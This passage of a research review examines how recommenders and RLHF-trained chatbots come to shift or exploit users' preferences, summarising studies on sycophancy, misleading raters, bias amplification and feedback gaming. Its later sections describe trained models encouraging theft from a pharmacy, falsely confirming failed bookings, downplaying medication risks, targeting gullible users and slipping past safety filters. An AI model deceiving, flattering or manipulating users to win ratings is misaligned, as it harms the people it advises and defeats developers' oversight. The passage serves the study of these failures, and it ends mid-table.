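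In this study, each simulated user's tastes are a direction on a circle, starting at around 130 degrees. Engagement with an item is the dot product of the user's preference vector u and the item's vector x, which is highest when both point the same way. Users choose more predictably in some parts of the circle, most of all around 270 degrees, so a recommender gets more engagement from users it has moved there. Under a rule adapted from economics, users drift towards tastes that the recommender's lists seem likely to satisfy, while giving some weight to their current tastes.

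The researchers trained the network on 7,500 simulated sessions of ten steps each. On 2,500 other sessions, it predicted preferences almost as well as a calculation that used the true rules of the simulation. It also forecast how preferences would evolve under a recommender that showed random lists, although it had no training data from that recommender.

A forecast alone doesn't tell the platform whether a shift is bad. Instead of defining bad shifts, Carroll and colleagues list a few safe shifts, which they trust not to be especially harmful, and flag anything that departs far from them. They use two. One is no change at all from the user's initial preferences. The other is the "natural" shift that would occur under a recommender showing random lists, which they treat as an approximation to having no recommender. The distance from a safe shift is

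D = Σ_t E[ x_t · u_t − x_t · u_t^safe ]

where x_t is the item the user chose at step t, u_t is the preference the user now has, and u_t^safe is the preference the user would have had under the safe shift. A large D means that the user enjoys items that the unshifted user would have disliked. In the earlier example of the month of coffee, each cup would score well with the convert and badly with the tea drinker she used to be.

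The penalised recommender maximises the equally weighted sum of three engagement scores, calculated under the preferences it has induced, the initial preferences and the natural shift. The figures below are averages over 1,000 simulated sessions. In this version, the recommenders trained directly on the simulated users, and the researchers used the true preference dynamics to calculate the scores. "Myopic" recommenders maximise engagement only at the next step, while "long-horizon" ones use reinforcement learning to maximise it over the session.

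| Engagement, scored by | Myopic, no penalty | Long-horizon, no penalty | Myopic, penalty | Long-horizon, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The preferences the recommender induced | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| The user's initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Preferences after a natural shift | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| All three combined | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, the long-horizon recommender gets the most engagement, 7.49, but the same items have no value to users under their initial preferences and negative value under their natural ones. With the penalty, engagement under the induced preferences falls by about 30%, to 5.28, while the combined score rises from 6.33 to 16.05. Carroll and colleagues call the loss of engagement slight, but it would probably matter to a company that sells advertising. The penalised recommender was trained to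 maximise exactly this combined score, so the rise gives no independent reason to weight the three standards equally, though it does show that one policy can do well by all of them at once.

A real platform could not read users' true preferences or safely train an untested recommender on those users, so the researchers repeated the long-horizon comparison with recommenders trained only on the learned model of users. The penalised recommender still did better, scoring 15.52 under the true dynamics against 3.36 for the unpenalised one. Scoring with the learned model also ranked the two correctly. It gave the penalised recommender 15.15, close to its true score, but gave the unpenalised one 7.17, more than double its true score. The error was therefore largest for the recommender that shifted users most, which is the one a platform would most need to detect.

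The baselines have two further problems. Carroll and colleagues accept that no list of safe shifts will be complete, so the method will penalise some harmless changes, such as an enthusiasm picked up from a good documentary. A platform's logs also begin after earlier recommenders have already influenced its users, so a forecast that starts from today's preferences treats the effects of past influence as normal. The researchers propose training another network to estimate users' initial preferences and simulating forward from there.

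### Cutting the path through the person

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, avoid having to judge preference shifts. They use the term "delicate state" for a part of the environment for which it is hard to specify a reward and which deliberate action can easily damage. A person's political beliefs are an example, since it may be unethical to rank them or to build a ranking into a machine. They let the agent influence the delicate state as a side effect but give it no incentive to do so.

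At each decision, the agent scores an action by the reward it would bring if the delicate state developed as it would have under a default action. In their notation, the objective is the utility

U(π, Z_ā, a)

where a is the action, π is the policy that the agent expects to follow afterwards, and Z_ā is the course the delicate state Z would have taken under the default action ā. Effects through every other channel still count. In terms of a causal influence diagram, the method cuts each path that leads from the decision to the reward through Z. Designers can estimate Z_ā by simulating a policy they trust, by applying a rule for how the state normally evolves, or by holding it at a fixed value.

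They illustrate this with an agent that has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round brings a reward of 1. The short way brings 10, but a person is standing on the path beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and collects 10. The path-specific agent values the short way as if the person were still standing there, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long way. If the person ends up in the river for some other reason, the agent takes the short way. The researchers also tested an agent that acted at random 10% of the time. It sometimes pushed the person in by accident and then went for the cold ice cream. They regard this as the right behaviour in many cases, because the agent responds to the world as it is without having planned the push. They note that a simple penalty for pushing would also have worked here, but their method is for states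 that nobody knows how to reward or penalise properly.

Farquhar and colleagues then returned to Krueger's simulated news site. They treated readers' interests as delicate but not their loyalty, assuming that a site may legitimately win regular visitors by serving them well. Population-based training chose which recommenders to copy using scores calculated with substitute interests instead of those the recommender had produced. Over 100 runs, all three ways of choosing the substitute reduced the drift in interests by similar amounts, with little effect on accuracy or loyalty and less than 15% added to training time. Context swapping looked better at first because it slowed learning. It eventually produced more drift because it made recommenders more accurate, and an accurate recommender keeps showing the same readers the same topics.

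Readers' interests still drifted under the path-specific objective. Even random recommendations changed them, because the simulation makes readers like whatever they see. Removing the incentive to influence a delicate state makes a system safe only if that state is what the paper calls stable, meaning that accidental side effects are unlikely to be bad. The researchers suggest that political opinions may be fairly stable, since people already withstand influences from many directions. But they note that the articles that most interest someone with a certain world view might be the ones that radicalise them, so a recommender could cause this just by predicting their interests well.

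The method also needs a simulator. Over more than one step, no experiment can measure a recommendation's effect along only some causal paths without further assumptions, because the experimenter would need to observe the same user both with and without the change in interests. A learned model of users such as Carroll's might simulate the case that can't be observed, and Farquhar and colleagues cite that work as progress.

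Two readers of a news site illustrate how the three remedies differ. Ana becomes interested in politics because a friend is running for office. Ben becomes interested because the articles the recommender predicts he will click happen to be political. Context swapping doesn't change how the recommender is scored, so it can still adapt to both readers. It only removes the incentive to shape their interests over time. The penalty on unsafe shifts would limit Ben's drift, but it would also discourage the recommender from adapting to Ana unless the forecast of her natural shift included the friend's campaign. The path-specific objective would let the recommender adapt to Ana, since each decision starts from her current interests. It would also let Ben drift, because it only withholds reward for changing his interests, and his change is a side effect.

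### Users who steer the recommender

Each of these remedies depends on the platform adopting it, and the platform may prefer to keep the engagement. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, asks what users can achieve alone. In his mathematical model, a deliberate part of the user's mind decides whether to engage with an item, and an impulsive part decides for how long. Users commit to a strategy, such as refusing certain items, and the algorithm responds by maximising total engagement given that strategy.

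Suppose a music listener wants calm songs at work, which are worth 10 to her, but also loves a singer whose songs distract her and are worth only 8. The singer's songs hold her for longer, so the service prefers to play them. Each time she refuses one, she loses the 8 but makes it more likely that the service will work out what she wants. Shirali proves that when enough other listeners want the tempting item for the service to offer it by default, refusing is worthwhile only if

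1 / (1 − γ) > r(b) / (r(b) − r(a))

Here r(b) and r(a) are the values of the better and the more tempting item, and γ is the weight she gives to the next interaction relative to the current one. The left side is her effective horizon, roughly the number of interactions she looks ahead. With these numbers, her horizon must exceed 10 / (10 − 8) = 5. A listener with a shorter horizon plays the singer whenever the service suggests it.

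A button that takes a little effort to press can shorten the required horizon, because it lets her express disinterest without giving up the song. If calm songs hold her attention half as long as the singer's songs do and pressing the button reduces her payoff by 0.5, the required horizon falls from 5 to 3.25 under Shirali's formula.

Shirali assumes that users know what each item is worth to them, that the algorithm knows their strategies and that interests stay fixed throughout a session. His model leaves out the influence that the other simulations include. Adding it would make the user's position worse, because a recommender that shifted her tastes would also be harder for her to steer back. If months of hearing the singer raised the value she places on the singer's songs from 8 to 9.5, the required horizon would rise from 5 to 20.

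### From simulated users to real platforms

All four simulations include the influence by design. Krueger and colleagues state that they built preference shifts into their news site, and Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which a long-horizon recommender would act on its incentive to shift preferences. Such experiments can show that a learner will find and use a way of changing people when one exists, and that a remedy fails even under favourable conditions, as context swapping did. They cannot show how strongly real recommendations change people's tastes, or whether a commercial system would find changing them easier than other ways of earning clicks. The simulated users have no friends, jobs or other sources of news to counter the recommender's influence, and their preferences don't depend on beliefs about the wider world. Simulations also cannot settle which changes are acceptable,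 and Farquhar and colleagues could not say how their readers' interests should ideally have developed.

Kasirzadeh and Evans point out that trials on real users raise their own ethical problems. Such trials can also observe only behaviour. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomised field experiment on a platform that ran a temporary content moderation campaign to promote a social good. The campaign increased engagement, and the increase lasted after the campaign ended. The researchers attribute this to the recommender, which treated behaviour prompted by the campaign as evidence of what users liked and changed their feeds accordingly. They support this explanation with data on what users saw, changes in the mix of categories in their feeds, and differences in effects between users, which help to distinguish it from persuasion or novelty.

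This is evidence from a working platform that a recommender can turn a brief change in behaviour into a lasting one. Unlike in the simulated cases, the initial push came from the campaign, not from a recommender that had learned to push. The lasting change was also in engagement, which can rise because people's tastes have changed or because their feeds now suit the tastes they already had. The researchers allow for the second explanation when they suggest that platforms could use such campaigns to discover users' latent preferences.

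## How RLHF rewards winning the rater's approval

A recommender's clicks come from its own users, while RLHF usually rewards a language model for pleasing paid raters, who may never use it. Which behaviour RLHF rewards depends on whose evaluation the training optimises and when that person made it. Carroll and colleagues describe three possibilities, which depend on how one divides a conversation into steps and how far ahead the training optimises.

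### Three readings of RLHF

Suppose a rater compares two answers to the question of whether frozen pizza is as healthy as home cooking. She believes it isn't, but one answer claims it is and cites an invented study. Judged by her initial belief, that answer is false and deserves a low rating. If the study convinces her, she rates it highly. Raters judge after reading, so the comparison data record opinions that the answers themselves may have changed.

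Under the final-reward reading, the person's evaluation at the end scores everything that led up to it. Carroll and colleagues apply this reading to standard RLHF by treating each token (a word or word fragment) that a language model writes as an action that may influence the rater slightly. The reading also fits the 2017 backflip experiments, because contractors chose between clips after watching them. The highest-scoring answer is the one that leaves the rater most approving, however it does so. Carroll and colleagues mention flattery, an authoritative tone and hiding information as possible means. They admit that the interpretation is something of a stretch. It also requires every rater to begin each comparison in the same state of mind, unaffected by the previous one.

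If a whole reply counts as a single action, the same training also fits the myopic-reward reading, in which only the next step counts. InstructGPT's single-answer training worked this way, and a chatbot trained like this chooses each reply as if the conversation ended there. The myopic and final-reward readings are compatible because the first concerns how far ahead the training looks and the second concerns when the rater forms a judgement. Carroll and colleagues leave open whether the myopic score reflects the rater's state of mind before or after reading the reply, which determines whether the pizza answer gets a low mark or a high one.

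The initial-reward reading applies when developers collect judgements once, freeze the reward model, and then train the system to maximise its total score over long simulated conversations. Carroll and colleagues imagine Charlie, whose therapy chatbot has a reward model fitted to his own preferences. If he endorsed unhealthy thought patterns when he gave his feedback, the chatbot may learn to encourage them, even if he would have come to question them by himself. Holding a person to the preferences they had when the system learned them is called reward lock-in. The chatbot can't gain by winning over a rater once the judging is finished, but it can still gain by steering Charlie towards whatever he used to approve of.

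All three readings make idealising assumptions, including that the record of an interaction reveals the rater's state of mind and that different people's minds change in the same way. Without these assumptions, the reward model blends the judgements of many people in different states of mind, and the result may not match any actual person's evaluation. Carroll and colleagues expect training on such a blend to reward undesirable influence as well, and they regard their three readings as favourable interpretations of current practice.

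### Agreeing with a rater and changing a rater

Carroll and colleagues suggest that the final-reward reading helps explain sycophancy. The best-known early evidence is in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), which found that five AI assistants were consistently sycophantic across four kinds of writing task. In existing comparison data, raters were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's views. People sometimes preferred a convincingly written sycophantic answer to a correct one, and reward models sometimes scored it higher. Optimising answers against a reward model sometimes made them less truthful. Sharma and colleagues concluded that human judgements are probably one cause of sycophancy.

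Sycophancy is weak evidence that RLHF rewards changing people, because a sycophantic model changes its answer to match the rater's opinion rather than changing the opinion. An influence incentive exists when every best-scoring policy changes how the person's evaluations develop, compared with the system doing nothing. Telling a pizza enthusiast that she is right changes that development only if it hardens her view or stops her from revising it. Either is possible, but a rating she gives straight after reading can't show whether it happened.

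The use of paid raters weakens the link further. The model's reward doesn't depend on whether a rater still believes the invented study the next morning, so training favours whatever wins her approval when she compares answers, and any lasting change in her is a by-product. The model then carries the habits that won her approval into conversations with users who were not part of its training. Carroll and colleagues note that when raters judge interactions in which they took no part, the direct incentive is to influence the raters. They leave to future work the question of when this also becomes an incentive to influence the people in those interactions.

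Misleading a rater comes closer to influence, because it changes what the rater believes. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) concludes that an imperfect learned reward led models to exploit human weaknesses and persuade evaluators of wrong answers. The researchers tested this by replacing the learned reward with a perfect one, which rewarded a question-answering model only for correct answers and a programming model only for programs that passed every test. The models became more accurate, but human approval rose only slightly or even fell. The question-answering model was not rewarded for good explanations, and its explanations were so unconvincing that evaluators tended to mark themselves as unsure. Approval is therefore a poor proxy for correctness, since evaluators can approve wrong answers and fail to approve correct ones. A perfect reward is possible only where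 someone can check the answer, and most requests to a chatbot have no answer key. The study also involved only narrow beliefs, about whether particular answers were right.

### Where in training sycophancy arises

Chat models usually go through three stages of training. Pretraining on a large body of text produces a base model, which predicts the next token. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it on example requests paired with good answers. Preference training comes last, using RLHF or a method such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. Researchers have mostly blamed sycophancy on preference training, but three studies from the autumn of 2026 complicate that account.

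Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined the comparisons themselves. An automated grader placed each answer on a seven-step scale, from strongly challenging the user's claim to explicitly validating it. On a set of 299 test items, the grader agreed with the majority of human labels 92% of the time. The researchers then counted how often the answer that people preferred was also the more agreeable one:

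| Dataset | Who chose | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers choosing as if they had written the request | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of an open platform | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Excluding ties, raters preferred the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena and 52% in Community Alignment. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if the answers differed only in agreeableness, these shares would correspond to a score bonus for agreeableness of about 0.35 in the first two datasets and 0.1 in the third. Reinforcement learning can amplify even a small bonus if it applies across many conversations, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues audited the data without training a model on it.

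Much of this agreement was appropriate, because the user was right. The more troubling cases are those in which the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim. In these cases, the preferred answer in Chatbot Arena was more often the more agreeable of the two, by a margin of 23.4 percentage points. The margin was only 3.4 points in HH-RLHF and slightly negative in Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena's voters are real users, who may be least willing to hear that they are in the wrong. But the datasets also differ in their questions and instructions, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of who is judging.

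An AI judge can introduce the same pressure without a human rater. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a language model to write grading rubrics for desirable values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The request didn't mention sycophancy, but the social harmony rubric rewarded answers that avoid "contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". For each of 20 values, they then trained a small model against rubrics that emphasised the value and against rubrics that prioritised its opposite. After 1,000 steps, the model agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases under the emphasising rubrics and 36.9% under the opposing ones. This gap of 3 points was up from 0.3 at step 10. The researchers had chosen these values because they seemed likely to encourage sycophancy, and 20 randomly chosen values produced gaps in both directions.

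Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested whether preference training adds much to what is already there. They used three open models whose developers had released a version from each stage, and gave every version three tests. One measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user argues back, one how often it sides with the user's stated opinion, and one how far it protects the user's self-image when giving advice. The scores are percentages, and higher means more sycophantic:

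| Test | Model | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Sides with a stated opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
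| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| Protects the user's self-image | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

After supervised fine-tuning, every model's score was already at least 92% of its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average, lowered it in four and left one unchanged. The largest late increase, from 81.8 to 93.5 for OLMo 3, came after preference training, when the developers added reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, which doesn't depend on a rater's approval. Yang and colleagues also found a pattern in each model's activations that corresponds to sycophancy and measured how strongly the training data triggered it. The four datasets that triggered it most in each model all came from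 supervised fine-tuning. The researchers consider this only suggestive, because the measurement doesn't show that those datasets caused the behaviour.

These models learned from comparisons through DPO or a variant of it, so the results may not carry over to a commercial model that developers optimise for longer against a reward model. Supervised examples also depend on human approval, because someone decides which answers are good enough to imitate. Yang and colleagues conclude that responsibility may lie more with developers' choice of data than with users' preferences.

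Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, argue that researchers disagree partly because the word "sycophancy" covers two behaviours. One is deference to a claim included with the question, such as "I think the answer is B". The other is capitulation, or dropping an answer after the user objects. Yao and colleagues used multiple-choice questions to measure both in 13 versions of models from five families.

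For deference, they separated how firmly a model holds its answer from how hard a claim pushes against it. The model's lead is

gap = log p(its own answer) − log p(the suggested answer)

and the push is the amount by which a claim reduces that lead. The model can switch to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the original gap. Suppose one model gives the right answer a probability of 60% and the suggested wrong one 20%, a gap of about 1.1. Another gives them 95% and 1%, a gap of about 4.6. A push of 2 makes the first model switch and leaves the second where it was, though the claim moved both equally. Fine-tuning and preference training made the leads roughly two to twenty times larger, so the finished models switched less often without giving the user's claim less weight.

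Base models already deferred to claims and gave more weight to a professor than to a stranger who is usually wrong. Yao and colleagues compared the ranking of different claims in each base model with the ranking in its released descendant, and the direction agreed in 196 of 200 comparisons. Some of this effect is cruder than deference, since merely mentioning that B was one of the options moved the models toward B at least half as much as a professor's endorsement of B did.

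Capitulation followed a different pattern. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", base models mostly kept their correct answers. Released models abandoned more than half of the answers they held least firmly and between 6% and 52% of those they held most firmly. If the user's reply named a wrong alternative, fine-tuned models adopted it 61% to 100% of the time, compared with 12% to 52% when the original question included the same claim. Even here, preference training was not the sole cause. In the Tülu 3 family, capitulation was highest after supervised fine-tuning and DPO reduced it, while in OLMo 2 it increased at every stage.

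The two studies conflict over base models, which abandoned correct answers more often than the models trained from them in Yang's test but much less often in Yao's. Differences between the tests might explain this. Yang and colleagues used a series of increasingly elaborate objections, including justifications and citations, and an AI judge marked the model's free-form replies. Yao and colleagues sent a single objection with no justification and measured the probabilities the model gave to the answer letters. A base model may be persuaded by an argument but ignore an expression of doubt. Yao's main experiments also covered only models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and their design excludes models that reason before they answer.

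Both studies found that sycophancy was already well established before raters compared any of the model's answers. A sycophantic model is therefore not, by itself, evidence that preference training taught it to exploit raters. The argument about incentives doesn't depend on that evidence, because it concerns which behaviour the training rewards, wherever it began. Preference training can reinforce a base model's deference, and where raters mildly favour agreement, the data do little to discourage it.

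### When the model's answers shape the preference data

RLHF can also infer the wrong preferences from raters whose opinions don't change. Raters usually compare answers that the model itself wrote, so the model's habits determine which choices they get to make. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) studies what happens when a model's better answers are also biased.

Researchers deliberately trained a model whose good answers tended to include an irrelevant keyword and whose poor answers tended to omit it. Raters chose the good answers, so the answers they chose tended to contain the keyword. A comparison records which answer won but not why, so the reward model learned to give higher scores to answers with the keyword. It did so in 77% of otherwise similar pairs. Reinforcement learning then raised the share of answers with the keyword from about 19% to nearly 100%.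 Most of the comparisons came from a language model standing in for human raters. The bias spread even though that language model chose the answer without the keyword in 79% of similar pairs. A survey of people showed the same pattern, with a biased answer beating an unbiased one in 36% of comparisons and the reverse in about 1%.

Hahm and colleagues found similar amplification of brand promotion, political propaganda and self-preservation when they generated several answers and kept the one the reward model scored highest. The amplification disappeared when biased and unbiased answers were equally good. Existing remedies, including repeated rounds of RLHF, didn't solve the problem without making the answers worse. The researchers planted the link between quality and bias, so the experiment shows that RLHF can amplify such a link but not how often one arises on its own. The failure resembles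 the riggable learning that Armstrong and colleagues described, in which an agent's actions determine what it concludes about its reward function.

Asking raters what they value only partly explains their ratings. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) used a public dataset in which 1,396 people first said how much qualities such as factuality and helpfulness mattered to them, and then rated 29,347 responses. Features that the survey never mentioned, including length, formatting and the language of refusals, were at least as strongly associated with the ratings as text measures designed to match the stated qualities. People who prized a quality did tend to favour models that other participants perceived as strong in it. But the stated priorities gave little indication of which concrete features the ratings would reward, and a reward model learns from those features.

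### When winning the verdict does change the person

Winning a rater's approval is separate from changing the rater only if the rater leaves after each comparison. Someone who talks to an assistant every day keeps her beliefs from one rating to the next, so an invented study that convinced her on Monday can still raise the rating she gives on Friday. Carroll and colleagues observe that if users rated every reply and developers trained on the total over a conversation, the objective would resemble real-time reward, which scores each moment by the person's evaluation at that moment. A single rating of the whole conversation would resemble final reward. In either case, changing the user early on could increase the reward later, as it did for the recommenders.

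Personalisation can make an assistant more likely to agree when it shouldn't. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models on fixed messages from invented users, with and without a one-paragraph profile of the user placed directly before the message. The profile raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average, and the rate rose in every model, by between 0.3 points (Claude 4.6 Opus) and 21.4 points (GPT-4o Mini). A profile of the wrong person made little difference. A long earlier conversation raised the rate by about 2 points, even when it was with a different user, while an equally long exchange about science and mathematics slightly lowered it. The models were not trained between conditions, so the changes came from how they used the information they were given. Agreement need not change a user's views. But a profile can include views that earlier conversations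 with the assistant helped to form, and an assistant that defers to those views reinforces its own influence.

Retraining can also lead an assistant to favor options that change people's preferences. Suppose the dinner assistant can serve stew, which the household rates 7 today and 7 tomorrow, or frozen pizza, which they rate 6 today and 9 tomorrow because they are acquiring the taste. If developers retrain the assistant on today's rating, stew wins by 7 to 6. If they retrain it on the two-day total, pizza wins by 15 to 14, although the assistant still chooses one meal at a time and has no explicit plan. Carroll and colleagues show that, in general, a system that always picks the option with the best predicted long-term result carries out a standard reinforcement learning procedure step by step if its developers keep updating those predictions from its own deployment. With accurate predictions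 and a stable environment, it converges on the best long-horizon policy. They cite YouTube's 2016 recommender, which ranked videos by expected watch time over a session, but add that real systems may fall well short of these conditions.

Retraining on immediate ratings does not reward the assistant for changing people's tastes, but it locks in changes that have already happened. If the household has come to like pizza by accident and now rates it 9 against stew's 7, a new reward model will learn that pizza is better, and the next assistant will serve it on purpose. Carroll and colleagues make this point about reward lock-in. They note that periodic retraining may not help, because the person restates the preference that the system gave them. Recruiting new raters for each round would break the loop only if those raters had not been using the assistant.

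## What models learn from users' own ratings

Chatbot users can rate answers too, usually with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. These ratings cost the company nothing, track customer satisfaction, and can help a model adapt to each person. But a model trained on them is rewarded for pleasing the same person it advises. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) ran the main controlled experiment on how this affects a model. They looked for feedback gaming, in which a model gets good ratings by manipulating the rater instead of doing the task well.

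### Repeated rounds of simulated thumbs

A thumbs up applies to a single answer, whereas RLHF learns from comparisons between two. Williams and colleagues therefore used Kahneman-Tversky Optimisation (KTO), which learns from single answers labelled good or bad. Its name refers to Kahneman and Tversky's theory that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. For an answer y to a prompt x, KTO measures how much more likely training has made that answer:

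g = log[ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ]

Here π is the probability under the model in training and π_ref is the probability under a fixed reference copy. Training then pushes up

σ(β(g − z)) for a thumbs up, and σ(β(z − g)) for a thumbs down

where z is the average of g over the model's own answers, β is a constant, and σ is an S-shaped function that converts any number to one between 0 and 1. Answers with a thumbs up become more likely relative to that average, and answers with a thumbs down become less likely.

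The researchers repeated this in rounds, as a company might if it kept retraining a deployed chatbot:

1. The current model talks to simulated users. Another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote about 128,000 openings for these conversations, and no run used the same opening twice.
2. A language model playing the user rates each reply from 1 to 10.
3. The best-rated sixteenth of the conversations count as thumbs up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs down.
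4. KTO updates the model on these labels, and the next round starts with the updated model.

The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that had already been through safety training. The same model also simulated the user, except in the advice setting, where they found it too unrealistic and used GPT-4o-mini. They trained until the ratings stopped rising, then tested the highest-rated version, which a company would probably choose.

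### What the model did in each setting

At first, every simulated user was gameable, meaning harmful behaviour could win their approval. Before KTO training, the model's behaviour was almost entirely unobjectionable, except in some of the advice conversations, and its safety training discouraged the answers that would score best. KTO could find those answers only through random variation in what the model wrote. Harmful behaviour still emerged within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued.

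In therapy talk, users describe a temptation such as gambling, drugs or theft, and rate encouragement highly. One simulated user, a pharmacist, was thinking of selling medication from her pharmacy to buy lottery tickets. The trained model called the plan clever and advised her to keep an eye on the inventory so nobody would notice.

In the booking setting, the user asks for a table or a flight, and the booking tool returns an error that only the model can see. Users tend to rate the model badly if it mentions the error. After training, the model often told users that the booking had succeeded. At other times it questioned whether they should go, or kept asking for details as if nothing had happened.

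In the advice setting, the user is unsure about doing something harmful for the first time. After the model replies, a second model estimates how likely the user is to go ahead, and the simulation uses that probability to decide at random whether they do. The user then reports back and rates the model again. Williams and colleagues designed the simulation so that users who go ahead have a good experience, which can raise their later ratings. The model learned to leave out the risks. For instance, it encouraged a transplant patient to trust their gut about skipping a dose of their anti-rejection drug.

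In the political setting, the model inferred the user's opinion from their question and agreed with it. It often did this before training, and after training it endorsed even the most extreme views.

These settings differ in whether the model changes the person or only exploits the rating:

| Setting | What won the rating | What changed in the simulated user |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Endorsing a temptation the user already felt | Nothing; the conversation ends after one reply |
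| Booking, false confirmation | Hiding the error | A belief about the booking, which the user would soon find to be false |
| Booking, discouragement | Raising doubts about the plan | Possibly the wish to go |
| Advice | Playing down the risks | What the user does, and through it the later ratings |
| Politics | Agreeing with the user's opinion | Nothing; the conversation ends after one reply |

Only the advice setting rewards the model for changing what the user does. It comes closest to an influence incentive, because the best-scoring replies alter how the user later evaluates the conversation. But the conversation ends after the second rating and the user never returns, so the model gets no reward for a lasting change in the user's preferences. Williams and colleagues therefore chose the term "feedback gaming" over the established "feedback tampering", which they felt suits deeper and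 more lasting changes to a person's preferences or values. They grant that one could describe the same behaviour mathematically as modifying the user's reward function. That description fits most easily if θ covers beliefs, as it does in Carroll's Dynamic Reward MDP, because a false booking confirmation then changes θ.

In real use, the effects of a conversation would continue past the point where the simulation ends. Someone who hears from a trusted adviser that one relapse is fine may well relapse. The therapy setting neither rewards nor penalizes the model for this, so the harm would be a side effect of getting a good rating.

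### Singling out two users in a hundred

Few real people would reward a therapist for encouraging an addiction, so the researchers next mixed gameable users with users who rated such encouragement poorly. Each user had a short background profile, like the memory that some assistants keep. The gameable users' profiles suggested that they were gullible or depended heavily on the chatbot, while the other users' profiles suggested that they were independent.

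When only 2% of users were gameable, the model still learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while treating nearly everyone else properly. The researchers illustrate this with Mateo, a cook who has been shouting at his staff and his wife. If his profile describes him as independent, the model praises him for recognising the harm and offers to explore its causes. If it describes him as gullible, the model responds to the same message by telling him that his staff are weak and that he should assert his dominance.

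Such a small minority matters because a model can tell users apart. Suppose 2% of users are gameable, and encouragement raises their ratings by 3 points and lowers everyone else's by 3. A model that can't distinguish the two groups would lose an average of 2.88 points per conversation by encouraging everyone (0.98 × 3 − 0.02 × 3 = 2.88). A model that can distinguish them can encourage only the gameable users, gaining 3 points from each and losing nothing on the rest.

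In follow-up experiments, half of the users were gameable and the researchers varied the clues:

- When the only difference was that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, the model learned the harmful behaviour faster than it had from profiles describing gullibility. The researchers suggest that an explicit mention of gullibility may make a safety-trained model more careful at first.
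- When the profiles were gone and the opening messages differed only subtly, the model struggled to tell users apart after one message but had no trouble after two.
- When the openings were identical, the model had to work out the user's type during the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others.

The 20% rate shows that targeting can also affect people who never rewarded the behaviour. Williams and colleagues expect the two rates to depend on how common gameable users are, because a model that is unsure which type of user it faces does best by acting as if the user is the more likely type.

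The researchers argue in *On targeted manipulation and deception when optimizing LLMs*, their summary on the forum LessWrong, that the number of gameable examples probably matters more than their share. A model doesn't need 5% of its training text to be about Paris to learn about Paris. If so, a larger user base makes the problem worse, because even a tiny share of its users can supply enough examples. Paid raters are harder to target, because a model usually knows nothing about the rater who will judge its answer and can only learn tricks that work on raters in general.

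Harmful behaviour also increased sharply in Google's Gemma-2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, although the researchers had spent less effort tuning the training for them. An earlier version of the method, which trained the model to imitate its best-rated conversations, gave similar results more slowly and less reliably.

### Safeguards and tests that missed the harm

Mixing standard safety examples into training did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the data. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training worked somewhat better, though none of the several versions of its instructions that the researchers tried was clearly best. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead. Users might never suspect this, though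 they would soon discover a missing reservation.

In the booking and advice settings, the judge often missed the subtler behaviour. In the booking setting it missed much of this behaviour even though it had been told that users couldn't see the tool's errors and that hiding an error was an example of deception. In therapy talk and politics, the judge removed most of the harmful conversations, but training on the remaining borderline cases still made the model harmful. The researchers suspect that the model extrapolated from small differences. If users consistently rate a slightly worse answer above a slightly better one, a model may learn to favour worse answers and produce some that are worse than any in its data. A developer would then have to check how answers compare with one another as well as whether each is acceptable.

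Standard tests gave little warning. The conference version of the paper, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), reports how the trained models scored on two tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language. Higher scores are worse:

| Model | Swayed by an answer the user suggests | Swayed by the user's opinion of a text | Toxic language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
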